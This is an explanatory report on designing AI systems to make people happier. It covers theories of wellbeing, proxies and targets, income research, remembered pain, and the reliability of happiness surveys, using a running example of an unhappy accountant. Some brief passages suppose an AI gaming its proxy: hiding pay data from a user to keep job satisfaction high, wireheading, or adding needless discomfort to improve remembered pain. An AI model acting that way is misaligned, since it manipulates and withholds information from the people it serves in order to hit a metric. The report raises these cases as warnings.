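# Designing machines to make people happier, and what they would have to measure

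## The proposal and the terms it uses

Some AI researchers propose building systems designed to make people happier, or more broadly to help them reach their goals and find meaning in their lives. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human intentions. Alignment researchers have mostly worked on preventing harms such as deception, help with weapons and loss of human control, but a system can avoid all of these and still leave its users no better off. Designing a system to do more requires an account of what a good life is, a way to measure it and a way to improve it. Psychologists and economists have worked on these questions for decades, and philosophers for much longer, without agreeing.

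Early versions are already in use. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a mobile app launched in 2024. Its chatbot, Sunnie, checks in briefly with users and recommends coping strategies, and the app compiles a weekly report on each user's mood. People also take personal questions to general-purpose chatbots. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, showing that 27% of conversations in which users sought personal guidance concerned health and 26% concerned careers. For example, an accountant who dreads going to work might ask an assistant whether to resign.

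### Terms

Affect is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. The two can differ. The accountant may feel wretched most weekday afternoons and still judge that her life is going well. In this report, happiness means both affect and life satisfaction unless the text specifies one. Meaning is a person's sense that their life has purpose, coherence and worth.

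Wellbeing is the widest of these terms and covers whatever makes a life go well for the person living it. Happiness may be all of wellbeing or only a part. The philosopher Chris Heathwood separates the questions of what happiness is, what causes it, and what ultimately benefits a person. A pay rise, for example, might cause happiness, but it is not happiness.

Two more terms come from engineering. A target is the quantity that developers build or train a system to increase. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure directly. The accountant's answer to a weekly question about her mood is a proxy for her affect. The number of times she opens the app is a much worse proxy, since she may open it most often in her worst weeks.

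### From positive computing to positive alignment

Calvo and Peters (2013), in *Promoting Psychological Wellbeing*, used the term "positive computing" for the effort to measure and design for technology's effect on its users' wellbeing. They took the term from a 2011 book chapter by Tomas Sander. They argued that the technology industry pursued productivity, security and lower cost on the unspoken assumption that these make people happier, but that thirty years of ever more computers had brought no unprecedented rise in wellbeing.

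In the *Happiness* section of his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2024) considers a more ambitious version of the idea, in which AI systems would themselves evaluate how their actions affect people. He defines happiness narrowly, as a feeling of pleasure or enjoyment. Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo are less strict about definitions in *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, published in The Gradient. They argue that developers can start with the imperfect measures psychologists already have, without waiting for an agreed theory, as long as nobody confuses those measures with wellbeing itself.

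Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) turned this into a research agenda in *Positive Alignment*. They define positive alignment as the development of AI that actively supports human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe and cooperative. They model it on positive psychology. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists concentrated on mental illness, and they could not learn what a good life is from the measures they built to diagnose it. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which indicates interest inside the leading companies but not a commitment by any of them.

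### The argument, premise by premise

The case for such systems starts with the claim that people often choose badly for their own happiness. Hendrycks mentions procrastination, overeating and drinking. A 2006 review by Hsee and Hastie, summarised in MindBlog's *Why don't we choose what makes us happy?* (2006), traces bad choices to two failures. People mispredict how they will feel, partly because they will be in a different state later than when they make the prediction. They also fail to act on correct predictions. A better forecast would help the accountant if she wrongly expects to hate every other job. If she already knows she would be happier elsewhere but stays anyway, she needs something more like a plan or encouragement to leave.

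The evidence on how well people predict their feelings is more mixed than popular accounts suggest. According to *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, people can usually tell whether an experience will feel good or bad, but they overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* recounts an objection from Levine and colleagues, who attribute much of this overestimation to the way researchers word their questionnaires. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* cites studies that found overestimates, underestimates and accurate forecasts. A cautious version of the premise is that people often know whether something will feel good or bad but misjudge by how much. That error can still lead to a bad choice in a case like the accountant's, where each option has good and bad sides and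 the answer depends on how large they are.

Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, studied choices directly. He set up a website where people stuck on a decision could toss a virtual coin, and he surveyed them two and six months later. Of 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 concerned quitting a job. Since chance alone decided who got heads (make the change) and who got tails (stay put), he could estimate the effect of changing on people whom the coin swayed:

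effect = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

If people on the fence judged their options correctly, this number should be close to zero, because neither option is better for them. For important decisions it was 2.2 points on a ten-point happiness scale after six months. For quitting a job it was 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.3, so the data fit anything from about 0.7 to 9.7. The coin raised the share of people who quit by only 7 percentage points, so the formula multiplies a happiness gap of less than 0.4 points by about fourteen. Quitting had no clear effect at two months. The participants were also an unusual group of mostly young, male, highly educated followers of Levitt's Freakonomics work who were willing to toss a coin over their careers. The study is good evidence that some people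 stay too long in jobs they are thinking of leaving, but it is weak evidence about how much they lose by staying and does not justify telling unhappy accountants in general to resign.

The next premise is that some causes of happiness lie outside a person's control. Hendrycks names the character of the people around us and the incomes of others. In *Inequality at work*, Card, Mas and colleagues tested the effect of others' incomes by telling a randomly chosen group of University of California employees about a new website that listed their colleagues' pay. Employees who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation then reported lower satisfaction with their pay and jobs, although their own salaries had not changed. Those above the median reported no gain in satisfaction.

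This premise supports building a personal assistant less than it supports building systems that work on institutions, such as pay policy or public health. Neither the accountant nor her assistant can set her colleagues' pay, and systems that work on institutions need far more power than an adviser does. An assistant whose only target is job satisfaction could even score better by hiding the pay website from her.

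The last premise is that a machine with more data could help. Hendrycks bases it on AI systems' impartiality and ability to analyse large amounts of information. Research on forecasting gives it some support. As *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) explains, people who forecast their own conduct build a scenario from their plans and set aside how similar plans turned out before. Outside observers rely more on past cases and are usually more accurate. A system with records of thousands of people who left accounting would be such an observer. But the paper itself finds that online prediction markets, where outsiders bet on other people's goals, also overestimate how often those people succeed.

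Feelings are also hard to predict. In *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (2022), algorithms accounted for 42% to 46% of the variation in negative affect among people in a 2013 Gallup survey, but only 26% to 30% of the variation in positive affect. Those figures concern differences between people, whereas the accountant needs to know what would change for her if she resigned.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether people follow an AI's personal advice and whether it improves their wellbeing. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK either to discuss health, careers or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes or to chat with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. The advice groups' wellbeing was then no higher than the hobby group's,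 and it had been slightly lower immediately after the conversation. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and improved later wellbeing a little, but not above the hobby group's level. The study shows that a model can influence people's decisions without improving their wellbeing. It tested only one conversation with a model from May 2024, far behind current ones, so a better system used for longer might still help.

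In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models, including GPT-4o, above the top-voted advice on Reddit. Their approval doesn't settle whether the advice benefits people, because it is a proxy for benefit. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues measured something much closer to the benefit itself.

The argument also creates a difficulty for its supporters. Economists have traditionally judged whether a policy helps people by what those people choose. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, observe that this test cannot work for policies meant to correct bad choices, because it assumes that the choices were good. If the accountant stays in her job, then by the traditional test, staying is right for her. A system meant to improve on people's choices needs some other standard of success.

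### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers offer three standard theories of wellbeing. Hedonists hold that it is the balance of pleasure over pain. Preference theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective-goods theorists hold that several things, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and happiness, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

Suppose the accountant has three options. She could move to a quieter team, where her days would be most pleasant. She could become a partner, which she has wanted for years and would still want if she knew what it was like, though the work would be stressful. Or she could run the finances of a small charity, with close colleagues and difficult, worthwhile problems, although the idea does not appeal to her and she would enjoy it less than the quiet team. A hedonist would recommend the quiet team, and a preference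 theorist would recommend the partnership. An objective-goods theorist could well recommend the charity, depending on how much weight the list gives to enjoyment and her own choice. More data about her would not resolve the disagreement, because the three advisers already agree on the facts.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes AI developers' usual approach as "preferentist", meaning that it treats a system as aligned if it satisfies the preferences of the person it serves. Laukkonen and colleagues object that users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. They add a fourth family of theories, in which flourishing means developing virtues such as courage and practical wisdom, and they decline to pick one theory over the others. Few people defend pleasure alone as a target for powerful machines, because a machine could meet that target by wireheading,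 which means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system without changing the person's life.

For everyday purposes the disagreement may matter less than it seems. Lehman and Ngo point out that people of very different views accept supportive relationships, engaging work and a sense of growth as parts of a good life. An assistant that helps the accountant deal with a bullying manager is doing her good under any of the theories. The disagreement matters more when she has to give up one good for another.

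### Scoring every action or improving known causes

Hendrycks distinguishes a general approach from an applied one. In the general approach, the system compares actions using a wellbeing function, a model that scores each available action by its expected effect on human wellbeing. The designers must decide how to weigh present pain against later happiness, how much the happiness of future people counts, and how much risk to accept. The accountant's case involves the first and last of these questions, since a job search may mean six bad months for an uncertain improvement. The scale is also a difficulty. Hendrycks cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's estimate that if a moment of experience lasts about three seconds, a life of seventy years contains roughly half a billion waking moments. For eight billion people, that makes about four billion billion.

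The applied version avoids most of this. Its designers choose something that social scientists have already linked to happiness, such as health, relationships, employment or trust within a community, and build a system to improve it. Examples include a tool for better medical diagnosis or one that makes dull jobs more interesting. The system does not have to determine what a good life is. The designers still rely on a proxy, though, so the benefit depends on whether the chosen factor affects happiness among the people the system reaches. The damage from a mistaken assumption about income, for example, would be limited to one wasted or misdirected programme, whereas an error in a wellbeing function could distort any decision made by a system that uses it.

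### Advising and acting

In either version, the machine may leave decisions to people or make them itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, defines five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role.

| User's role | What the accountant's assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Operator | Lists vacancies when she asks for them |
| Collaborator | Plans the job search and drafts applications with her |
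| Consultant | Leads the search and asks about her preferences |
| Approver | Applies for posts, and stops for her consent before risky steps such as sending a resignation letter |
| Observer | Handles everything, while she can read a log and press an off switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of such systems, adopts the same scale and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. Systems at the lower levels can still do harm. When three quarters of users report following a chatbot's advice, a company can change what many people do by changing that advice.

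The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more hopeful about advice. In *Brave new world?*, he argues that AI "choice engines" could make up for missing information and correct biases while leaving people free to choose. He also allows that they might require consumers, not just nudge them, to take account of costs to others. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* describes a later paper in which he goes further, arguing that the traditional case for free choice assumes the chooser knows best, and that an AI system may know better. The essay responds that the greatest danger of a choice engine is its effectiveness.

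Laukkonen and colleagues look instead at who sets the goal. They compare a good assistant to a doctor or lawyer, whose client wants expert judgement but keeps the final say. They distinguish guidance that users have authorised from goals that someone else imposes on them. By this test, an assistant is acceptable if the accountant asks it for blunt career advice. The same software would be unacceptable if her employer installed it to keep staff contented and reduce resignations, even if the conversations were identical.

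### The working parts

Any system of this kind, whether it advises or acts, has five parts. For the accountant's assistant they might look like this:

| Part | Its job | In the accountant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Fixes what the system should increase | Her life satisfaction a year from now |
| Measurement | Supplies a proxy for the target | A short weekly questionnaire |
| Prediction | Estimates what each option would do to the target | Expected satisfaction if she stays, changes teams or resigns |
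| Action | Turns the estimates into something done | A suggestion to ask for a transfer before resigning |
| Feedback | Compares results with predictions and corrects the system | Her questionnaire scores over the following months |

Each part can fail while the others work. The questionnaire may record the accountant's mood that morning when the target is her satisfaction with life. The prediction may be based on data from people who resigned in a better job market. She may ignore a sound suggestion.

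Learning from feedback is hard because the assistant never observes what would have happened without its advice. If her scores rise after the transfer, the cause may be the new team or the end of the tax season. Pooling data from many users does not remove the problem. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who followed the chatbot's personal advice improved more than people who did not, and a system that learned from this comparison alone would rate its advice as effective. But in the hobby group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies also improved more than those who did not.

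## Which kind of happiness to aim at

The accountant's assistant targets her life satisfaction a year from now. Its designers could have picked her affect or her sense of meaning instead, and the choice can change the advice she gets. Suppose the assistant predicts her scores, from 0 to 10, in two of the jobs open to her. The figures are invented.

| | Affect | Life satisfaction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
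| Quieter team | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Partnership | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Suppose a woman is choosing between a partnership and a job on a quieter team. She would feel better day to day on the quieter team, but she would be more satisfied with her life and find more purpose in it as a partner. An assistant aiming at affect would recommend the quieter team, and one aiming at life satisfaction or meaning would recommend the partnership.

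Designers who want to use all three scores have to weight them. If the weights for affect, life satisfaction and meaning are a, l and m, the partnership leads by

lead = −2a + l + 2m

With equal weights, the partnership scores higher by a third of a point. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the quieter team scores higher by 0.3. The quieter team also scores higher, by half a point, if the designers leave out meaning and weight the other two equally. More data about the accountant would not show which weights are right. Choosing equal weights is not neutral either, because it treats a point of affect as worth as much as a point of meaning.

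### Income and the three measures

The example would matter little if affect, life satisfaction and meaning always rose and fell together. Income is one way to test whether they do, because researchers have compared it with all three.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used experience sampling. A phone app asked 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments of the day, collecting about 1.7 million reports, and also asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Both their feelings in the moment (affect) and their life satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income, so a doubling of income was associated with about the same gain for low earners as for high earners. But income had a correlation of only 0.17 with life satisfaction and 0.09 with affect. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences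 between people that income accounted for, which was about 3% for life satisfaction and less than 1% for affect.

This contradicted a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which found that affect stopped improving at an income of around $75,000 while life satisfaction continued to rise. The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They reported that affect levelled off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people. Among the happiest 30%, it rose faster above that income than below it. They attributed the earlier plateau to the 2010 study's yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people gave the happiest possible answers, so the questions could identify unhappy people but could not separate the fairly happy from the very happy.

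Even the smaller plateau is uncertain. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the joint paper took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it from the phone data. When he estimated the shape from the data, a curve did not clearly fit better than a straight line.

The size of the relation between income and happiness matters more for a designer than its exact shape. Killingsworth and colleagues put the gap in typical affect between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 at about five points out of 100. They also cite the 2010 study's finding that a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache. These figures compare different people at one time, so they do not show what a pay rise would do for any of them. The phone users were volunteers, not a representative sample. *Money Does Not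 Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of large American and German surveys that found no relation between income and daily happiness.

People in richer European countries tend to have better moods as well as higher life satisfaction. *Economic development and emotional well-being* compared 33 European countries and found that national income per head correlated at 0.85 with emotional wellbeing and 0.75 with life satisfaction. The two measures of happiness correlated at 0.81 with each other, so a target based on either would often rank whole countries similarly.

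Life satisfaction is much higher in rich countries, but people in poor countries more often say that their lives have an important purpose or meaning, as Stevenson shows in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener had found the same pattern in 2013, though it disappeared once they accounted for how religious each country was. A milder version of the contrast seems to exist within Japan. In government data from 2024, people with higher incomes reported somewhat more *ikigai*, a Japanese term for what makes life worth living, but income was much more weakly linked to *ikigai* than to life satisfaction. Volunteering and community activities mattered more for *ikigai* than income did.

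Stevenson concludes that income does little for meaning, not that it harms it. A system aiming at life satisfaction would therefore have more reason to raise incomes than one aiming at meaning, which might do better to protect the time people spend with neighbours or at church. Neither system could safely rely on these correlations alone, since volunteers may differ from other people in many other ways.

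### Experienced and remembered happiness

A designer who settles on affect still has to decide when to ask about it. How a person feels during an event (experienced happiness) can differ from how they rate the whole event afterwards (remembered happiness), even for something as simple as pain.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested this on 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For half of them, chosen at random, the doctor let the tip of the tube rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. Patients reported their pain every minute on a scale from 0 to 10, and later rated the total discomfort on a similar scale.

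| | Usual procedure | Milder end |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Discomfort remembered | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Patients who had the milder end remembered the procedure as less bad, but the trial does not show that they suffered more in total. Average pain multiplied by duration was about the same for both groups, and the small differences in each measure could be due to chance. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes a clearer case. Volunteers went through a short, painful exposure to cold water and a longer one that added a less painful ending, and most chose to repeat the longer one.

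A machine could exploit this. Suppose a procedure lasts three minutes, with pain rated 4, 8 and 7 in successive minutes, for a total of 19. If memory is roughly the average of the worst minute and the last one, the patient will remember it as 7.5. Adding two more minutes rated 2 each would raise the total to 23 but lower the remembered score to 5, so a system that minimised remembered pain would add them.

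Real memories follow this rule only roughly. In the colonoscopy trial, remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst moment, 0.33 with the final minutes and only 0.10 with duration. But a memory that matched average pain exactly would create the same problem, because adding mild pain lowers the average, from 6.3 to 4.6 in the invented example.

There can be good reasons to improve a memory. Colonoscopy can prevent deaths from bowel cancer if patients come back for it, and 53% of those who had the milder end returned, compared with 48% of the others. That gap could be due to chance, though it became clearer when Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' medical history. A patient might well accept three more uncomfortable minutes for a better chance of returning, but the benefit would be to her health. A system that aimed only at remembered happiness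 would add the minutes even if they had no medical value. The accountant's assistant could similarly schedule an extra hour of mildly tedious work after her worst meeting, so that she goes home with a better impression of the day.

### Adding up people and moments

One way to avoid this mistake is to count every moment as it happens. For a system that affects many people, the general target is then a weighted sum:

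H = Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢₜ hᵢₜ

Here hᵢₜ is the happiness of person i at moment t, and wᵢₜ is the weight the designers give it. The two Σ signs mean a sum over all people and all moments. Two more minutes of pain always make the total worse.

Nobody can measure more than a tiny part of this sum. Bloom's estimate, which Hendrycks cites, is half a billion three-second moments in a lifetime, or roughly 19,200 in each sixteen-hour waking day. At that rate, the 1.7 million reports in Killingsworth's study would cover about 90 days of one person's waking life. A system would have to estimate nearly all the terms, and its designers would have to choose the weights before it could add them up.

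The economists Richard Layard and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve work through these weights in *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, a chapter of their wellbeing textbook. They replace moments with years and use life satisfaction for h. Their unit, the WELLBY (wellbeing-year), is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year.

**The future.** They multiply happiness t years from now by (1 − δ)ᵗ, where δ is a yearly discount rate. The British government uses 1.5%, which gives a year of happiness 50 years from now 47% of the weight of one today, and a year a century away 22%. They justify the discount only by uncertainty about the future. The rate barely matters for the accountant. If a job search lowers her happiness by two points for half a year and then raises it by half a point for ten years, she loses 1 WELLBY and gains about 4.6 with discounting, or 5 without it. The rate matters much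 more for climate decisions, which affect people not yet born.

Some decisions affect how many people will be born. If a system counts the total happiness of everyone who might exist, it could increase that total by raising the birth rate, even if each person were less happy. Layard and De Neve avoid this by counting WELLBYs (wellbeing-years) per person born. Longer lives still raise this figure, but only if happiness is above zero, so designers must also decide what level of happiness counts as zero.

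**Risk.** Suppose the partnership would give the accountant either 8 or 4, with equal chances, and her present job would give her 6 for certain. Both have an expected score of 6, so they rank equally under a plain sum. Many people would prefer the certain 6. A designer can reflect that caution with a curve that flattens as happiness rises, such as a square root. The gamble then scores 2.41 on average and the certain job 2.45. The formula doesn't determine how strongly the curve should bend, and an adviser could reasonably leave that to the accountant.

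The same curve can describe a concern for the worst off. If one person scores 8 and another 2, their total is 10, the same as if both scored 5. Adding the square roots of the scores instead gives 4.24 for the unequal world and 4.47 for the equal one. Layard and De Neve connect this to risk through a thought experiment by John Harsanyi and John Rawls, in which people choose between societies without knowing who they will be. Anyone who dislikes risk would then want fewer people at the bottom.

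The extreme version, which Rawls's work inspired, counts only the least happy person. A system following it would refuse to help a billion people if that made this person slightly worse off. Layard and De Neve prefer to start with the plain sum of everyone's happiness and check whether different curves change the ranking of options. They accept that research cannot settle which curve is correct.

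Designers also have to decide whether to apply the curve to single moments or to whole lives. Applying it to moments gives priority to the worst ones, including a bad toothache in a very happy life. The toothache matters less if the curve is applied to whole lives, because priority then goes to people whose lives have gone badly.

### Life satisfaction as the single target

We still have to choose what h measures in the weighted sum. Layard and De Neve (2023), in *What Subjective Wellbeing Is and Why It Matters*, argue for life satisfaction. When one policy is better for health and another for income, they say, a government can choose coherently only if it compares them against a single objective. Life satisfaction provides one, and it lets citizens rather than experts set the weights. When the accountant rates her life at 7, she has already balanced her stress against her status and her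 friendships. Her answer also covers more than a day or two, and anyone can understand the question.

They reject measures of meaning because virtue is a means to happiness and people cannot report on their own virtue. They note that Nazis felt that what they did was worthwhile. This is a good reason not to treat such reports as evidence of virtue, but a weaker reason to ignore them as evidence of meaning, since the accountant can report whether her work feels worthwhile even if she is wrong about its value.

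In *Why single-item measures of wellbeing are best*, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues defend the single question against indices that combine several. They object that researchers choose the weights in an index. For example, Indonesia ranks well above Sweden on the Composite Flourishing Index, and they argue that this ranking reflects the weights rather than how Indonesians and Swedes evaluate their own lives.

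The strongest objection is that a person's overall judgement depends on how the question prompts them to think. The *World Happiness Report*, which Helliwell and Layard help to edit, asks people to place themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) compared the ladder with a direct question about life satisfaction, using answers from about 197,000 people in 22 countries. In every country, answers to the direct question were more closely related to what people reported about the rest of their lives, such as their health, relationships and purpose. An earlier study had suggested that the ladder question makes people think mainly of money and status.

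The same survey undermines the Indonesian example, because Indonesians reported higher life satisfaction than people in any of the other 21 countries. Their high rank therefore does not depend only on the researchers' weights. People in different cultures may use the scale differently, so the ranking itself is doubtful. But if choosing between two reasonable questions about life as a whole can change which country comes first, it could also change which job an assistant recommends to the accountant.

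### Affect as the target

Affect avoids that difficulty because people only have to notice how they feel, not make an overall judgement. Layard and De Neve describe it as an even more direct measure of experience than life satisfaction, and they consider it essential for short events such as a country walk. It also fits naturally into the weighted sum, since feelings happen at particular moments. During a colonoscopy, for example, probably nothing matters more for the patient than how much it hurts.

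They use it less than life satisfaction mainly because it is difficult to collect over long periods, though phones have already reduced this practical problem. The deeper objection is that people care about things other than how they feel. When Kahneman and colleagues asked roughly 900 Texan women to reconstruct their previous day, the women reported better feelings while watching television (an average of 3.6, where 6 would be the best possible) than while looking after their children (3.0). An assistant that maximised affect might advise a mother to watch more television and see less of her children. She could agree that this would make her evenings more pleasant and still think it was terrible advice.

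The philosopher Robert Nozick made the objection more general in 1974 with an imaginary machine that gives people any experience they want. Many people say they would not connect themselves to it, because they want their lives to be real. Layard and De Neve reply by reversing the choice: someone already enjoying the machine can leave it only for a real life of solitary confinement in a rat-infested cell. Staying in the machine then looks sensible. The reply shows that avoiding great misery can matter more than living a real life, but it does not show that reality has no value, which is what aiming at affect alone assumes.

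### Keeping several measures apart

Some researchers would not choose a single kind of happiness. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) define flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, and they ask about six areas: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Many rich countries do well on financial security and the ladder question but report less meaning and poorer relationships than middle-income countries such as Indonesia and Mexico. A single score would hide this difference. *Response to Response* (2024) adds that few researchers would accept one question as a measure of depression or heart disease risk, and that there is no reason to accept one for wellbeing.

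Measuring life satisfaction and affect separately helps catch harm. If the accountant becomes a partner and her life satisfaction rises while her affect falls sharply, an assistant that records both can warn her, while one that records only life satisfaction would count the move as a success.

The strongest objection to using several measures is Layard and De Neve's point about choosing between policies. Separate measures cannot rank two options when each option scores better on a different measure. For the accountant's two jobs, they give a table of scores but no ranking. Combining the measures into an index gives a ranking, but someone has to choose the weights. Requiring every measure to meet a minimum has the same problem, because someone has to choose the minimum.

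The objection is more serious for a system that makes decisions than for one that gives advice. An advisory system can show the accountant the scores and let her decide. It can also ask her for the weights, as the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, does with users of its Better Life Index. A system that accepts or rejects jobs on her behalf needs the weights in advance. So does one that divides a health budget among thousands of people, who would not all choose the same weights.

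## Measuring happiness by asking people

Once designers have chosen a target, they need a proxy for it. The most direct one is people's answers to questions about how they feel or how their life is going. Psychologists and government statisticians have tested such questions for decades, so developers do not have to invent their own. The questions work well for comparing large groups, but much less well for determining whether an assistant's last suggestion helped one person.

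### The main instruments

The *World Happiness Report* uses the Cantril ladder, on which people choose a step from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). The OECD prefers a plainer question in its current guidelines for national statistical offices. The shortest survey in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) begins: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0 to 10, then rate how worthwhile the things they do are and how much pain they felt over the past week. The three questions take about a minute. By 2023, nearly 90% of OECD countries asked about life satisfaction in national surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). A developer who uses the same wording can therefore compare users with the general population.

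The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and the ratings add up to a score between 5 and 35.

The WHO-5, a World Health Organization questionnaire, covers mood and energy over the past two weeks. One of its five statements is "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". People mark how often each statement was true, from "at no time" (0) to "all of the time" (5), and the total is multiplied by 4 to give a score out of 100. If someone marks 3, 2, 2, 1 and 3, her total is 11 and her score is 44. The OECD counts scores below 50 as low. Raising two of her answers by one step each would bring her score to 52, so an AI assistant should not treat crossing 50 as a big change.

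The PERMA Profiler is longer because it measures several parts of a good life separately. PERMA stands for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, which the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed as the five pillars of flourishing. Each pillar has three questions, such as how much of the time people feel they are making progress towards their goals. Each pillar's score, from 0 to 10, is the average of its three answers. Eight more questions cover negative emotion, physical health, loneliness and overall happiness.

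Two other methods measure affect closer to the moment. One is experience sampling, which gave Killingsworth about 51 reports per person in the study of income. The other is the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes, such as the drive to work or lunch with a colleague, and rate their feelings in each. Researchers average the ratings, weighted by the length of each episode. If the accountant rates eight hours at work as 2 and four hours at home as 5, her average for the day is 3. The OECD recommends a simpler version for people who are already keeping a time diary. They rate each activity from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant), which adds about five minutes.

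Longer questionnaires are not always worth the extra effort. The table gives two kinds of reliability, both on a scale where 1 is perfect. Retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions. Internal consistency is how closely people's answers to the different items in a questionnaire agree.

| Instrument | Questions | Typical reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Cantril ladder | 1 | 0.59 on retest after two weeks, for a similar single question |
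| Satisfaction with Life Scale | 5 | 0.82 on retest after two months |
| WHO-5 | 5 | Internal consistency usually above 0.8 |
| PERMA Profiler | 23 | Internal consistency of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, depending on the pillar |
| Experience sampling | One or more per prompt, several times a day | Rises with the number of reports |
| Day reconstruction | Several per episode, up to an hour in all | 0.64 on retest after two weeks |

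The two-week figures come from a 2008 study in which Alan Krueger and David Schkade questioned the same women twice. Some of the change in their answers was probably real, so 0.59 may understate how well a single question works. If the errors in different weeks are unrelated, averaging four weekly answers raises a reliability of 0.59 to about 0.85. For an assistant, asking one question every week is probably better than asking 23 questions once.

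Developers can find most of these instruments in *The State of Well-being Metrics*, which the engineers' association IEEE compiled for its initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. The guide recommends combining people's answers with objective data, because the two can differ. Crime may fall, for example, while people feel no safer. The guide's claim that the OECD's first guidelines, from 2013, definitively settled whether happiness can be measured was premature, because a serious challenge to the whole method appeared a few years later.

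### How relabelling the answers can reverse a ranking

Suppose a company asks 100 people in each of two teams how happy they are and gives them three possible answers. The figures are invented.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit team | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Tax team | 10 | 65 | 25 |

To calculate an average, the company has to turn the words into numbers. With the usual labels of 0, 1 and 2, the audit team averages 1.20 and the tax team 1.15, so the auditors seem happier. But the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" may be larger than the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". With labels of 0, 1.5 and 2, the auditors average 1.40 and the tax team 1.48. The tax team ranks higher whenever the middle label is above 1.2. The company can't tell from the answers which labels are right, because people chose words, not numbers.

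The reversal is possible because the audit team has more people at both ends of the scale. If it had more very happy people and fewer who were not too happy, it would score higher under any labels that kept the answers in order.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that even this would not be enough. Each answer covers a range of feelings, and two people who both say "pretty happy" may be far apart. Without assumptions about those ranges, the auditors are certain to be happier on average only if three things are true:

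- no auditor is in the lowest category
- nobody in the tax team is in the highest category
- the share of auditors who are very happy is at least as large as the share of the tax team who are pretty happy.

The last condition covers the worst case, in which the tax staff who answered "pretty happy" are all at the top of that range and the auditors who answered "very happy" are all at the bottom of theirs. Real surveys almost never meet these conditions.

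Researchers usually get round the problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that the ranking is then safe only if both curves have exactly the same spread. If they do not, stretching one end of the scale reverses it. Suppose each level of happiness h is replaced by e^(ch), where a larger c stretches the top of the scale more. For a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

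exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

When the top of the scale is stretched, a larger spread raises a group's average. If the auditors have a mean of 0.6 and an SD of 1, and the tax team has a mean of 0.5 and an SD of 1.2, the tax team has the higher average once c is above 0.45. That is a fairly mild stretch, since it would take a c of 1.29 to make the auditors' happiness as skewed as American incomes. If the group with the lower mean has the smaller spread, stretching the bottom of the scale enough also reverses the ranking.

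Bond and Lang (2018) tested findings on nine well-known topics, including how happiness changes with age, marriage, children and disability. None of the findings held without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. Where the data allowed, they also tested whether different groups used the answers in the same way, and rejected this assumption each time. If more men than women say "very happy", men may be happier, or they may have a lower standard for saying so. Data from a three-point scale cannot be used to test for such a difference in standards.

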